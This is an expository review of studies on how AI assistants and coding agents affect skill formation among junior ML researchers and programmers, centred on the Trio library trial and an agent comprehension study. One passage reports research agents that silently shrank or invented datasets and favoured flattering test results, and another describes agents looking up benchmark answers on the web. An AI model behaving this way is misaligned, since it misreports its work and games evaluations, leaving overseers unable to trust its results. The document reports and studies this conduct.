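# How Junior Machine-Learning Researchers Build Skill When They Work with AI

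## What junior ML researchers learn by doing research

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer writes. ML research is mostly experimental. A researcher has an idea for a better model or training method, writes code to try it, runs the code on specialised chips for hours or weeks, and compares the score with what existing methods achieve. A junior ML researcher is a student, fellow or new employee who does this work but cannot yet run and judge a project alone. Courses cover the mathematics, and juniors have learned most of the rest through apprenticeship, by doing smaller parts of an experienced person's work under that person's guidance.

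AI systems now do much of this work. A chat assistant answers questions and writes code, which the user puts in place. A coding agent edits files and runs code itself, so the user mostly instructs and reviews. Either can speed up a project, but it is harder to measure whether they help or hinder skill formation, meaning the growth of a person's ability to do the work without AI.

### The usual tasks

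A common first assignment is to reimplement a published paper. The junior's version often scores a few points lower because the paper omits details, such as how the original team cleaned the data or how fast they lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). Spending a week tracking down these details teaches the junior which ones matter and to be somewhat wary of published numbers.

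Junior researchers learn to make careful comparisons by running baselines and ablations. A baseline is an older or simpler method that the new one has to beat, and a junior who tunes it properly may find that the new method's advantage shrinks. An ablation removes one part of a method and repeats the experiment to see whether that part contributed anything. Because ML code can be wrong and still run to the end, a junior debugging a training run has to guess at causes from signs such as a curve that flattens too early, and learns to try the quickest test first. Reading a few hundred training examples shows the junior what the model can and cannot learn from them. When writing up the work, the junior has to decide how strong a claim the results support.

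As researchers gain experience, their tasks become less precisely defined. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes new employees fixing a fault that someone else has specified, more experienced ones designing their own approach to a goal, and the most senior deciding which problems are worth working on.

Much of what people learn by doing research is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that repeated contact with instruments, failed runs and imperfect data gives scientists the background they need to recognize an odd result. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is writing about laboratory science and argues from experience rather than measurement. The argument probably also applies to ML, where training logs and score tables take the place of instruments, but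 there are no studies of junior ML researchers to confirm it.

### How much of the work AI does in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. As of May, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the company's newly merged code. In September, Campbell (2026) reported a broader measure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude "leads" that 26% in the sense that a person gives high-level direction and supervises while the AI does most of the work, according to 杨's Chinese-language news report, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. The share had been under 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own.

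How much this speeds up progress is less certain. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks on the question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI help with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

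People still do the judging. At OpenAI, they set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and they intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, likewise puts people ahead of AI in tacit experimental understanding and in picking questions that are important rather than merely tractable. That lead may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a next step. The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments where the human had chosen badly and another copy of Claude did the grading. Even so, its best model beat the human choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025.

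OpenAI also mentions that several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments, and that attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The agents solve the problems faster, but at those sessions a junior could also hear which questions an experienced colleague asked first.

### A test score that is too good

Suppose a junior researcher trains a model to recognise ten hand gestures from video. Forty volunteers have each recorded several clips. A script cuts the clips into single frames, shuffles the frames, and sets a tenth of them aside as the test set, the data used to score the finished model. The model scores 99%, while published methods reach about 80% on people who were not in the training data.

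The cause is data leakage, which means that information from the test set got into training. Because the script shuffled frames rather than people, nearly every test frame has a near-duplicate in the training data, showing the same person in the same shirt a fraction of a second earlier. The model can score well by matching these near-duplicates. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) calls this form subject leakage and lists three general signs of leakage: unusually high accuracy, overly smooth learning curves, and few confusions between classes. The program still runs when these signs are present. Experienced researchers miss leakage too. The same paper cites a review in which Kapoor and Narayanan found it in at least 294 papers, drawing on 22 studies across 17 disciplines.

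A junior who finds the leak alone must first doubt the score, which takes some memory of what scores usually look like. The junior then considers the possible explanations, such as that the idea really is that good, the scoring code is wrong, or the test set is easy. The junior checks which gestures the model mixes up and finds that it separates even two that look alike to a person. The junior then pulls up the closest training frame for each of twenty test frames and sees the same faces and the same shirts. After the junior splits the data again by volunteer, the score drops to 78%, slightly worse than the published methods. This may have taken two days, and the idea has failed, but the junior has learned to split data by whatever the model must generalise to and has practised the suspicion that led to this rule.

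With a chat assistant, the same junior pastes in the script and asks why the score is so high. The assistant identifies leakage and points to the line that causes it. The junior still noticed that the score was suspicious but didn't have to search for the cause. One junior might then ask how to confirm the diagnosis and run the check, while another might ask for a corrected function, paste it in and move on.

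A coding agent can also take over the job of doubting a result. If a junior asks a good agent to train the model and report its accuracy, the agent may notice the faulty split, group the frames by volunteer, rerun everything and return 78% with a line of explanation. The project gets the right number within the hour, but the junior never sees the 99% and has no chance to doubt it. The junior could recover part of the lesson by reading the agent's changes and asking what accuracy the old split would have given, but the task doesn't require this.

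Agents do not always get this right, and their mistakes can be hard to see from outside. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task that could not have appeared in any training data and flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, a model cannot be expected to score above 80% without using the test labels, so a higher score would suggest that it had used them. Neither system did this, but both sometimes cut down the supplied dataset or made up their own without mentioning it in the paper they wrote. Both also favoured experiments with strong test scores even where training or validation results were weak. An AI auditor that saw only the finished paper classified such flaws correctly 51%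 of the time, which is about chance. When it was also given the logs and code, it reached 74%. Current systems are much stronger than these 2025 ones, but seeing the process is still more useful than seeing only the write-up, whichever system did the work.

Leaks can also occur that a junior would not find by reading their own script. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, the partly trained models that other researchers build on, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were absent from their input. Giving no credit for those items lowers some scores substantially and changes the ranking. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes another kind of leak, in which an agent looks up the answer on the live web during the test. A junior who has learned only to ask for a check of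 the split would miss both kinds. To recognise them, the junior needs the more general habit of asking how a model could have got its score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Performance and learning

The agent's route is the best of the three by the usual measures, because it produces a correct number soonest. But those measures capture performance, which is how well someone does while practising, with any help included. Learning is the change that remains after a delay and under new conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws this distinction from a review by the psychologists Soderstrom and Bjork, who found that either can occur without the other. A person can struggle for two days, produce a failed experiment and still come away more able, while someone who performs well can retain little.

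Part of the explanation is what Bjork and Bjork call desirable difficulties. Practice that feels harder often produces longer-lasting learning than practice that goes smoothly. Recalling something, checking whether an approach is working and correcting one's own errors all take effort, and that effort seems to be part of how the skill forms. In the leak example, the effort consists of doubting, listing rival explanations and comparing frames. A tool that removes this effort can also remove the practice that builds the skill.

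Not all difficulty helps a junior learn, though. A junior who struggles for three days with incompatible software versions learns almost nothing about research. A task can also be too hard for a beginner to benefit from. Fan cites a semester-long trial with 329 students in which novices who got only reflective prompts often failed to make any revisions in response. The principle is therefore a reason to ask which effort the help replaces, rather than to refuse all help.

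### Fan's notation

Fan, at the University of Illinois, gives the pieces of this problem separate symbols. Z is the kind of help that someone assigns: full answers, hints, feedback, or an evaluation of the person's own attempt. A is the mental work the person then actually does. Y is the immediate output, such as working code. K₀ is unassisted capability at the start, and K₁ is the same capability after a period of use, which the tester measures with the tool removed and which includes retention over time and transfer to new problems. Skill formation is the difference:

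ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Fan treats A as a profile across several kinds of work rather than a single amount. In the gesture example, the profile might look like this.

| Part of the work | Junior alone | With a chat assistant | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: noticing that 99% is odd | Junior | Junior | Agent, or nobody |
| Planning: choosing what to check | Junior | Mostly the assistant | Agent |
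| Generation: writing the new split | Junior | Assistant | Agent |
| Verification: confirming the cause | Junior | Junior, if they run the check | Agent, unless the junior repeats it |
| Correction: rerunning and revising the claim | Junior | Junior | Agent |

Z influences A but doesn't determine it. A junior can click through hints passively, or can take a complete answer from an agent and test it rigorously. ΔK can't be inferred from Z or Y. Company figures such as agent workdays or merged code measure use and output, and Fan complains that such data come mostly from people whose skill has already formed. However, someone skilled in one subject can still be a learner in another, such as a professional engineer who picks up an unfamiliar library.

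### Random assignment and effect size

We would learn little about ΔK by comparing juniors who use agents with juniors who don't, because the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, weaker or busier juniors may be more likely to use agents. In a randomized experiment, researchers assign each junior a kind of help by chance, so prior skill, motivation and everything else balance out on average. If the groups later differ by more than chance would readily produce, the difference comes from the help.

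The experimenter randomizes Z, but participants choose A themselves. If participants who asked for explanations learn more than those who asked for solutions, asking for explanations may have helped them, or keener people may be more likely to ask for explanations. In the evidence Fan reviews, three trials randomized the type of help, but none randomized the mental work.

Researchers usually state the size of a difference as Cohen's d:

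d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ typical spread within the groups

The spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores usually lie from their group's average. If one group averages 70 on a quiz and the other 62, with a spread of 16, then d is 8 divided by 16, or 0.5. For bell-shaped scores, an average member of the higher-scoring group would outscore about 69% of the other group. Dividing by the spread lets a reader compare tests with different scales, but it does not show whether the quiz measured anything that matters in research. A large d from a small trial is also weak evidence, because chance can shift a small group's average considerably. Fan suggests planning for effects of only 0.1 to 0.2 when studying students in ordinary coursework, which would take thousands of participants. The experiment on learning the Trio programming library, in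 which AI help lowered quiz scores, had far fewer.

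## The experiment on learning the Trio programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers work with Trio, a library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant, and everyone was then tested without AI. Shen did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic, and Tamkin works there.

Trio is a Python library that lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a download. It is less well known than asyncio, Python's standard library for the same purpose, and it involves concepts that fluent Python programmers may never have met. The participants were therefore experienced programmers but new to Trio. Junior ML researchers are often in a similar position, because a new project can require an unfamiliar library, but the trial did not set out to recruit ML researchers.

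### The tasks and the quiz

The participants came from a crowdworking platform, where people take on short paid jobs. All had more than a year of Python experience, wrote Python at least weekly and had tried AI coding tools. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 to work with AI and 26 to work without it.

Everyone started with a short warm-up exercise without AI, then had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other was to write a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. The tasks came with starter code and a short, tutorial-like explanation of the ideas involved. Both groups could search the web. The AI group also had a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution to either task if asked. Every participant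 was paid a flat 150 dollars and told to finish as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's post about the trial, they also knew that a quiz would follow.

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven Trio concepts. Tests in computer science courses usually use four kinds of question: debugging, code reading, code writing and concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because those questions penalise syntax errors that a programmer can fix in seconds with a web search or an AI query. They kept the other three because a person supervising AI-written code needs to debug it when it fails, read it to follow what it does, and understand the library's concepts to judge whether it uses them properly. The trial therefore can't show whether either group could have written a new Trio program alone, which is what many programmers would mean by having learned the library.

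### Four pilots

Shen and Tamkin needed four pilot studies to make this design work. In the first, with 39 people, 35% of the participants in the no-AI condition used AI anyway. In the second, with 107 people and stricter warnings, about 25% still did, some of them on the quiz as well. If AI use lowers learning, cheating on the tasks would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is, and cheating on the quiz would make the scores meaningless. They moved to another platform, where they used screen recordings to confirm that people followed the rules.

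In the third pilot, with 20 people, participants scrolled back and forth through the quiz and worked out answers from code in other questions, so the researchers split the quiz across pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because with five, the AI group might have met more concepts by getting through more tasks.

In the fourth pilot, which also had 20 people, the AI group finished faster (d = 1.11) and scored much lower on the quiz (d = 1.7). But only 60% of the no-AI group finished in time, compared with 90% of the AI group, and the recordings showed people without AI losing time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio. For the main study, the researchers added hints on that syntax. They also planned for a quiz effect of 0.85, half the pilot's, because estimates from small pilots tend to be too large.

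### The gap in scores

In the main study, the no-AI group scored 4.15 points higher on average (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one trial in a hundred. If scores followed a bell curve, an average member of the no-AI group would outscore about 77% of the AI group. Adjusting for how quickly people finished the warm-up barely changed the effect size (d = 0.725).

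The AI group took about 23 minutes on the tasks and the no-AI group about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). This comparison may slightly understate how much time AI saved, because four of the 26 people without AI reached the 35-minute limit during the second task, so their recorded times are shorter than the times they needed. Everyone with AI finished.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. This ordering is tentative because Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison, and splitting 14 questions three ways leaves only a few of each kind. Participants seem to have partly noticed the effect. The AI group reported learning less, and one member wrote that they got lazy and read the introduction to Trio less closely than usual.

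Most reports of the trial give the gap as 17%. InfoQ, for example, reported in the headline of its *Anthropic Study* that AI assistance reduces developers' "skill mastery" by that amount. The figure comes from Shen and Tamkin, who present it as the 4.15-point gap expressed as a share of the 27-point quiz, but that share is about 15%. Anthropic's post gives the averages as 50% and 67%, which are 17 percentage points apart, yet its chart puts the no-AI group at about 65%, which fits a 15-point gap. The 17% isn't the relative drop either, since a fall from 65% to 50% is about 23%. The figure may be a slip, though Shen and Tamkin posted a revised version four days after the original and its listed corrections do not mention it. The effect size doesn't depend on the 17% figure, because a d of 0.738 with 26 people per group gives a p-value of about 0.010.

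### How precise the estimate is

With only 26 people per group, the true effect could be quite far from 0.738. The usual approximation for the standard error of d, which measures how much d would vary from one such trial to the next, is:

SE ≈ √[(n₁ + n₂) ÷ (n₁ × n₂) + d² ÷ (2 × (n₁ + n₂))]

With n₁ = n₂ = 26 and d = 0.738:

SE ≈ √[52 ÷ 676 + 0.545 ÷ 104] ≈ 0.287

95% interval ≈ 0.738 ± 1.96 × 0.287 ≈ 0.18 to 1.30

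If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This one excludes zero, so the trial is reasonable evidence that AI access lowered scores on this quiz, but much weaker evidence of how much. The spread within the groups was about 5.6 points (4.15 ÷ 0.738), so the interval runs from a loss of roughly 1 point out of 27, which would hardly matter to a working programmer, to a serious loss of more than 7.

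There is also reason to suspect that the true effect is below 0.738. In a trial of this size, the observed d must be at least about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so if the true effect were 0.3, any significant result would overestimate it.

### What the errors may have taught

Shen and Tamkin think the no-AI group learned more largely because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them. They watched the screen recordings and logged each error participants got when they ran their code. The median participant got three errors without AI and one with it. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without any errors, ten had AI.

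Many of the errors were typos, such as a misspelled variable name, from which programmers learn nothing about Trio. Others came from misunderstanding how Trio works. Trio relies on asynchronous functions, which can pause while they wait so that other work continues. To run one, the programmer writes `await` in front of the call. Without `await`, the call only creates a coroutine, an object that represents work not yet started, and the programmer gets a warning that the coroutine "was never awaited".

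Programmers can make a related mistake when they start several functions at once. In Trio they do this inside a nursery, a block of code that does not end until everything started in it has finished. The programmer has to pass the nursery the function itself, `delayed_hello`, rather than a call to it, `delayed_hello()`. The call gives Trio a coroutine where it needs a function, and the program stops with a type error.

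To fix either mistake without help, a programmer has to work out how a function differs from a coroutine. Three of the quiz's seven topics covered this difference: when to use `await`, how to start Trio functions, and how to debug a coroutine that never ran. Participants who got working code from the assistant were much less likely to see these messages. The explanation is therefore plausible, but it also suggests that the gap depends partly on the choice of questions. A quiz on topics that rarely cause errors might have shown a smaller gap.

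The blog post *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* objects that some people in the AI group kept going back to the assistant to fix or check their code, took the longest in that group, and still scored worst. If errors and time on the task produced learning, these people should have done well. This is a good objection to the idea that merely running into errors helps, but a weaker one to the idea that resolving them helps, because these participants left the fixing to the assistant. Others in the AI group ran into many errors, fixed them on their own and averaged 65%.

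A later experiment offers a little support, though only from what five participants believed about themselves. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java program alone and another with a chat assistant, then look for faults the researchers had planted in both. In interviews, five participants said they knew where to look because of their own earlier mistakes. A stronger test would randomize whether participants encounter the Trio errors and whether they get help with them. Neither experiment did this.

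### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI group into six patterns according to what people asked, how often they asked and how much time they spent coding.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
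| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Started with a question or two, ended by handing over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Had the assistant repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

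The groups add up to 24 of the 26 people. One person's recording was missing, and the paper does not account for the other.

Of the 25 people with recordings, 21 asked the assistant for at least one explanation, and the other four asked only for code. The time people spent interacting with the assistant helps explain why AI saved so little time on average. Some spent up to 11 minutes, and one person took six minutes to compose a single query.

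The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69% and the 12 in the bottom three about 33%, weighting each pattern by its size. The top half did at least as well as the no-AI group. This does not show that AI does no harm to people who use it to understand, because participants chose their own pattern, and those who asked only about concepts may have known more to begin with. Prior knowledge did vary, since 38 of the 52 participants had used asyncio before. Anthropic states in its post that this analysis does not establish cause.

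The labels "high-scoring" and "low-scoring" also make the contrast look stronger than it is, because the researchers applied them after seeing the quiz results. Dividing the no-AI group by score would produce a wide gap too. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is an average of two people's scores.

InfoQ cites a similar result from a ten-week study by Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič, in which 32 undergraduates learned the web library React. Students who used AI more for writing and debugging code got lower final grades, while using it for explanations was not significantly linked to grades. These students also chose how to use the AI, rather than being assigned a kind of help.

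### How far the result reaches

The trial took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. The quiz measured what people had picked up on first contact with the library, not what they would remember or could do after months of use. The gap might close once people in the AI group had to maintain their own Trio code, or it might widen if they kept handing each new problem to the AI.

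The payment and instructions probably encouraged participants to delegate to the AI. They were paid the same whether or not they understood Trio, had been told to hurry, and had no reason to think they would need the library again. One participant in the AI group wanted to understand Trio better but felt there wasn't time. A junior researcher who will work with a library for the next year has more reason to slow down, though a conference deadline can create similar pressure to hurry.

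GPT-4o is now an old model, but it could already solve both tasks completely, so a stronger model would not have helped much more on problems this small. The way people work with AI has changed more. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to cause larger losses, since users no longer have to write questions or copy code across. They did not test this, but *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) examines what people understand after working with coding agents.

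Of the 52 participants, 29 had at least seven years of coding experience, 19 had four to six, and only four had one to three. By that measure most were not junior, although InfoQ describes them as "52 junior engineers" and Anthropic's own post calls them "mostly junior". The software writer Graham Lee, in *Opinionated Read*, takes the results for the least experienced participants to show that AI made them much faster without reducing what they learned. But there were only four such participants, two in each group, which is too few to support a conclusion either way. Using AI might reduce learning more for real novices, because they have less background to fall back on. It might also reduce it less, if novices working alone would spend the hour on basic syntax, as some people did in the fourth pilot.

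The groups also differed slightly from the start, as small random groups usually do. Before the trial, six people in the no-AI group and three in the AI group got full marks on a five-question check of asynchronous programming, but the AI group was faster on the warm-up. The researchers report adjusting for warm-up speed but not for the earlier check, so a little of the gap could come from what people already knew.

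*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* makes the broader complaint that the trial compared people with tools to people without them. The no-AI group worked in an unfamiliar browser editor, apparently without code completion, while the AI group had an assistant to handle the syntax. This is a fair reason to distrust the comparison of times. It casts less doubt on the quiz result, because we would normally expect people with worse tools and more stress to learn less, yet the no-AI group scored higher. Worse tools could explain the higher scores if the extra struggle itself taught them, but that is close to the researchers' own explanation.

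### Goedecke's criticism

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when they hand it to AI. He objects mainly to the finding that AI saved no time. He points out that half the AI group retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and calculates that the remaining AI users were 25% faster.

The count is right if it includes people who both retyped and pasted. Nine participants retyped the code, four mixed retyping with pasting, nine only pasted, and four mostly wrote their own. But the 25% looks too high. Shen and Tamkin say that the 13 who retyped some or all of the code took about as long as the no-AI group, roughly 25 minutes. The whole AI group averaged 23 minutes, so the other 13 must have averaged about 21, or some 16% less time. These averages are rounded, so the real figure could be somewhat higher.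 Dropping the retypers also undoes the random assignment, so the difference may partly reflect that people who paste are quicker workers in general. Still, Goedecke is right that the trial is poor evidence against a speedup for people who paste or use agents. His point doesn't change the learning result, since those who retyped and those who pasted had similar quiz scores.

Goedecke also argues that people who learn less per task may learn more overall if they finish more tasks. At the speeds measured in the trial, the AI group would complete about 11 tasks in the time the no-AI group needed for 10, but its quiz scores were about 77% as high (50% against 65%), so the extra tasks would not make up the difference. The four delegators would complete nearly 13 tasks, but their scores were only 60% as high as the no-AI group's. This estimate is crude because quiz scores do not add up across tasks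 and later tasks may teach different things. An agent that finished the work in a tenth of the time could change the result, if the user learned anything from each task.

### Related experiments since

No one appears to have repeated the Trio experiment with new participants. The closest later trial addresses the worry about the immediate quiz by testing recall again after two days. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed data from 55 undergraduates, most of whom had no more than a year of experience in C. The students had 30 minutes for three short C exercises, using either ChatGPT or a web search with its AI features turned off. Those with ChatGPT wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less about it. They scored 41% against 53% on a recall test straight afterwards, and 39% against 52% when they retook it two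 days later. The effect sizes were 0.71 and 0.77, close to the one in the Trio trial.

In that experiment, at least, the gap was still there after 48 hours. But some of the test questions were about details of the students' own solutions, and people remember code better when they wrote it. No question required them to solve a new problem. Taking the same test twice may also have helped both groups remember. Bergh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with beginners in Python that found no significant effect on retention immediately or after a week.

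Oertel and colleagues had each participant work both with and without AI, so differences between people affect their comparison less. Participants found 88.5% of the planted faults in code they had written alone and 80% in code they had produced with the assistant. They also took about 22% less time per fault in the code they had written alone, though this difference was barely significant (p = 0.043). The experiment tested how well people understood one particular program, not whether they had learned a library. Oertel and colleagues also mention two studies, with 21 and 15 participants, that found no major difference in comprehension or no gain from AI, but studies that small could easily miss an effect of the size seen in the Trio trial.

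A larger trial suggests the opposite effect. Fan reports that Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants access to an assistant. They found that access raised participants' later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

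## What programmers understand when a coding agent writes the code

Shen and Tamkin did not test whether people learn even less from a coding agent than from a chat assistant. The closest test so far, in *(Im)Paired Programming* by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, measured how well people understand a program they have just made with an agent.

### Building a small web game

The researchers recruited 59 computer science students at two US colleges and kept the 54 who passed the attention checks. Most were master's or PhD students, so they were closer to junior ML researchers than the participants in most such trials are, although the task was web programming. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, where players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column.

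Students were randomly assigned one of two tools, both running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files and showed each change for the student to accept or reject. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only short explanations or generic snippets of up to five lines, so its users had to write the game themselves.

Afterwards, each student answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. They then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot for this part. The researchers hadn't told the students about either test beforehand.

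The agent group built more accurate games in less time but scored much lower on the questions (d above 0.80, p < 0.002). The average score, weighting the four kinds of question equally, was about 67% with the agent and 84% with the chatbot.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions and page elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
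| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

About half of the overall gap comes from the questions that asked students to pick out their own snippet. Agent users scored little better on these than the 50% expected from guessing. But the two snippets did the same thing, so a student could choose the wrong one and still know how the game worked. These questions mostly test memory for code, which is also worse when people use an ordinary chat assistant. In the experiment with C exercises, Bergh and Vassar found that 48% of ChatGPT users could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 85% of those without AI.

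The results on the questions about purpose are more worrying, because agent users could see the snippet and still often couldn't explain what it was for. Yet they predicted the effect of a change as well as the chatbot users did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. Both groups got about a quarter of these questions wrong, so easiness can't fully explain the result. The result is somewhat reassuring for research, where planning an ablation also means predicting the effect of changing part of a program.

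### Extending the game without the agent

Agent users did slightly better on the extension, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Using a simplified model, the researchers estimated the difference at about 4 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −16 to 24. The model splits this difference into two opposing effects. Starting from a more complete game raised agent users' scores by about 18 points, and understanding the game less lowered them by about 20.

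When the researchers controlled for initial accuracy, in effect comparing students whose first games were equally good, the result reversed and the agent users did worse. This adjustment is justified because half of the 12 scoring rules for the extension fail automatically if the game has no way to place symbols or detect a win, so students with unfinished games started at a disadvantage.

The adjustment also creates a problem, because students were randomly assigned a tool but not the quality of their first game. A student who finished the game with the limited chatbot was probably a better programmer than one who finished it with the agent. Comparing the two therefore favours the chatbot group, and controlling for a short background quiz removes only part of that advantage. The trial provides strong evidence that agent users knew less about their code, but much weaker evidence that this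 made them worse at extending it.

### How the agent hid differences in skill

Before the task, students took the background quiz, which had 12 questions on web programming. The researchers used regression to estimate how much the accuracy of students' games tended to rise with their quiz scores, in each group separately. Among chatbot users, students with higher quiz scores built more accurate games. Among agent users, the two scores had no clear relationship, and weaker students submitted code about as accurate as stronger students' code.

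Understanding still depended on background. In both groups, students who had done better on the quiz also answered more of the questions about their own code. This matters for how supervisors judge juniors, because the agent-built games alone wouldn't have shown which students knew web programming, but asking them about the code could have.

This is partly because the task was easy for the agent. Nearly everyone who used it scored highly, so there was little variation in scores for skill to explain. A harder project might have separated the students again. But GPT-4.1 is already an old model, and as agents improve, projects have to be harder before you can judge a person's skill from the output.

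### Habits that went with low understanding

Of the 27 agent users, 25 pasted in the task's requirements at least once, and 79% of all prompts were of this kind. Those 25 students averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. The nine students who translated requirements into code terms, for example by naming the page element they wanted to change, averaged 74%.

Students who reviewed changes more carefully also understood their code better. Six students who sometimes accepted changes just by sending another prompt averaged 62%, while seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%. The careful reviewers had higher quiz scores to begin with, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Even the careful reviewers understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

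In Balepur and colleagues' data, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code had slightly lower comprehension, at just under 64%, than those who copied the requirements, although the paper names copying as the habit with the lowest comprehension. This seems to conflict with the Trio experiment, where people who asked for explanations did well. With only six students, the result may be chance, or they may have asked because they were already lost. All of these comparisons are exploratory, and the same student can appear under several habits.

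The agent users seem to have known that they understood less. They rated their understanding lower than the chatbot users did, and across both groups students' ratings tracked their scores. They still preferred the agent. One chatbot user thought the limited tool was useful for learning but wondered why anyone should learn if AI could build the whole thing.

### The comparison group also had AI

The researchers gave both groups AI partly because people told not to use it often do anyway, as happened in the Trio pilots. But they deliberately limited the chatbot, and five students tried to get around the limits through their prompts. An ordinary chat assistant would have written the whole game on request. The trial therefore mainly compares writing code with having it written, and doesn't help much in choosing between an agent and an ordinary assistant.

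Oertel and colleagues provide partial evidence, since their participants used an ordinary chat assistant rather than a coding agent. When participants searched for planted faults, they found 80% of those in the code they had made with the assistant, compared with 67% in a third program, which they had never seen. So they did learn something about the code by prompting for it, reading it and fitting it in.

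The assistant also saved participants about ten minutes of programming, but they spent about 30 seconds longer searching for faults. For programs this small, using the assistant seems worthwhile, as long as it doesn't matter that they missed more faults than in code they wrote alone. Participants who kept more of the assistant's code, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each fault.

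Understanding one's own code is also different from gaining a general skill, which is what Fan's ΔK measures. A student might learn how a web page responds to a click but forget which loop they used, or know one file thoroughly but be unable to write another. Balepur and colleagues prepared enough quiz questions to retest web skills in a later study but did not retest them in this one. Junior researchers still need to understand their own code, whatever else they learn, because the person reporting an experiment has to know what the code did.

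### Trials of learning to program

The evidence on general programming skill is more mixed. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023) reports an early controlled study in which 69 children aged 10 to 17 learned Python over about three weeks. Half could use Codex, OpenAI's early code generator. The children worked through 45 code-writing tasks, each followed by a task in which they modified code by hand.

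Children who used Codex scored 1.8 times as high on the code-writing tasks as those who didn't, and they were no worse at modifying code. On tests without AI, the two groups did not differ significantly, either right after the training or a week later. This may be partly because the modification tasks made the children work with the generated code immediately instead of moving on. Codex is far weaker than current agents, but it solved 41 of the 45 writing tasks from their descriptions alone, so the children could have delegated most of the writing.

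Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, ran two experiments with university students, almost all of them new to Python, and pre-registered their hypotheses and plans for both. Participants had 45 minutes for 24 short lessons with exercises, and half could ask ChatGPT for help. Everyone then took a test of 20 programming questions without AI. Participants earned one euro for each correct answer, which gave them a financial reason to learn, whereas the Trio experiment paid a flat amount.

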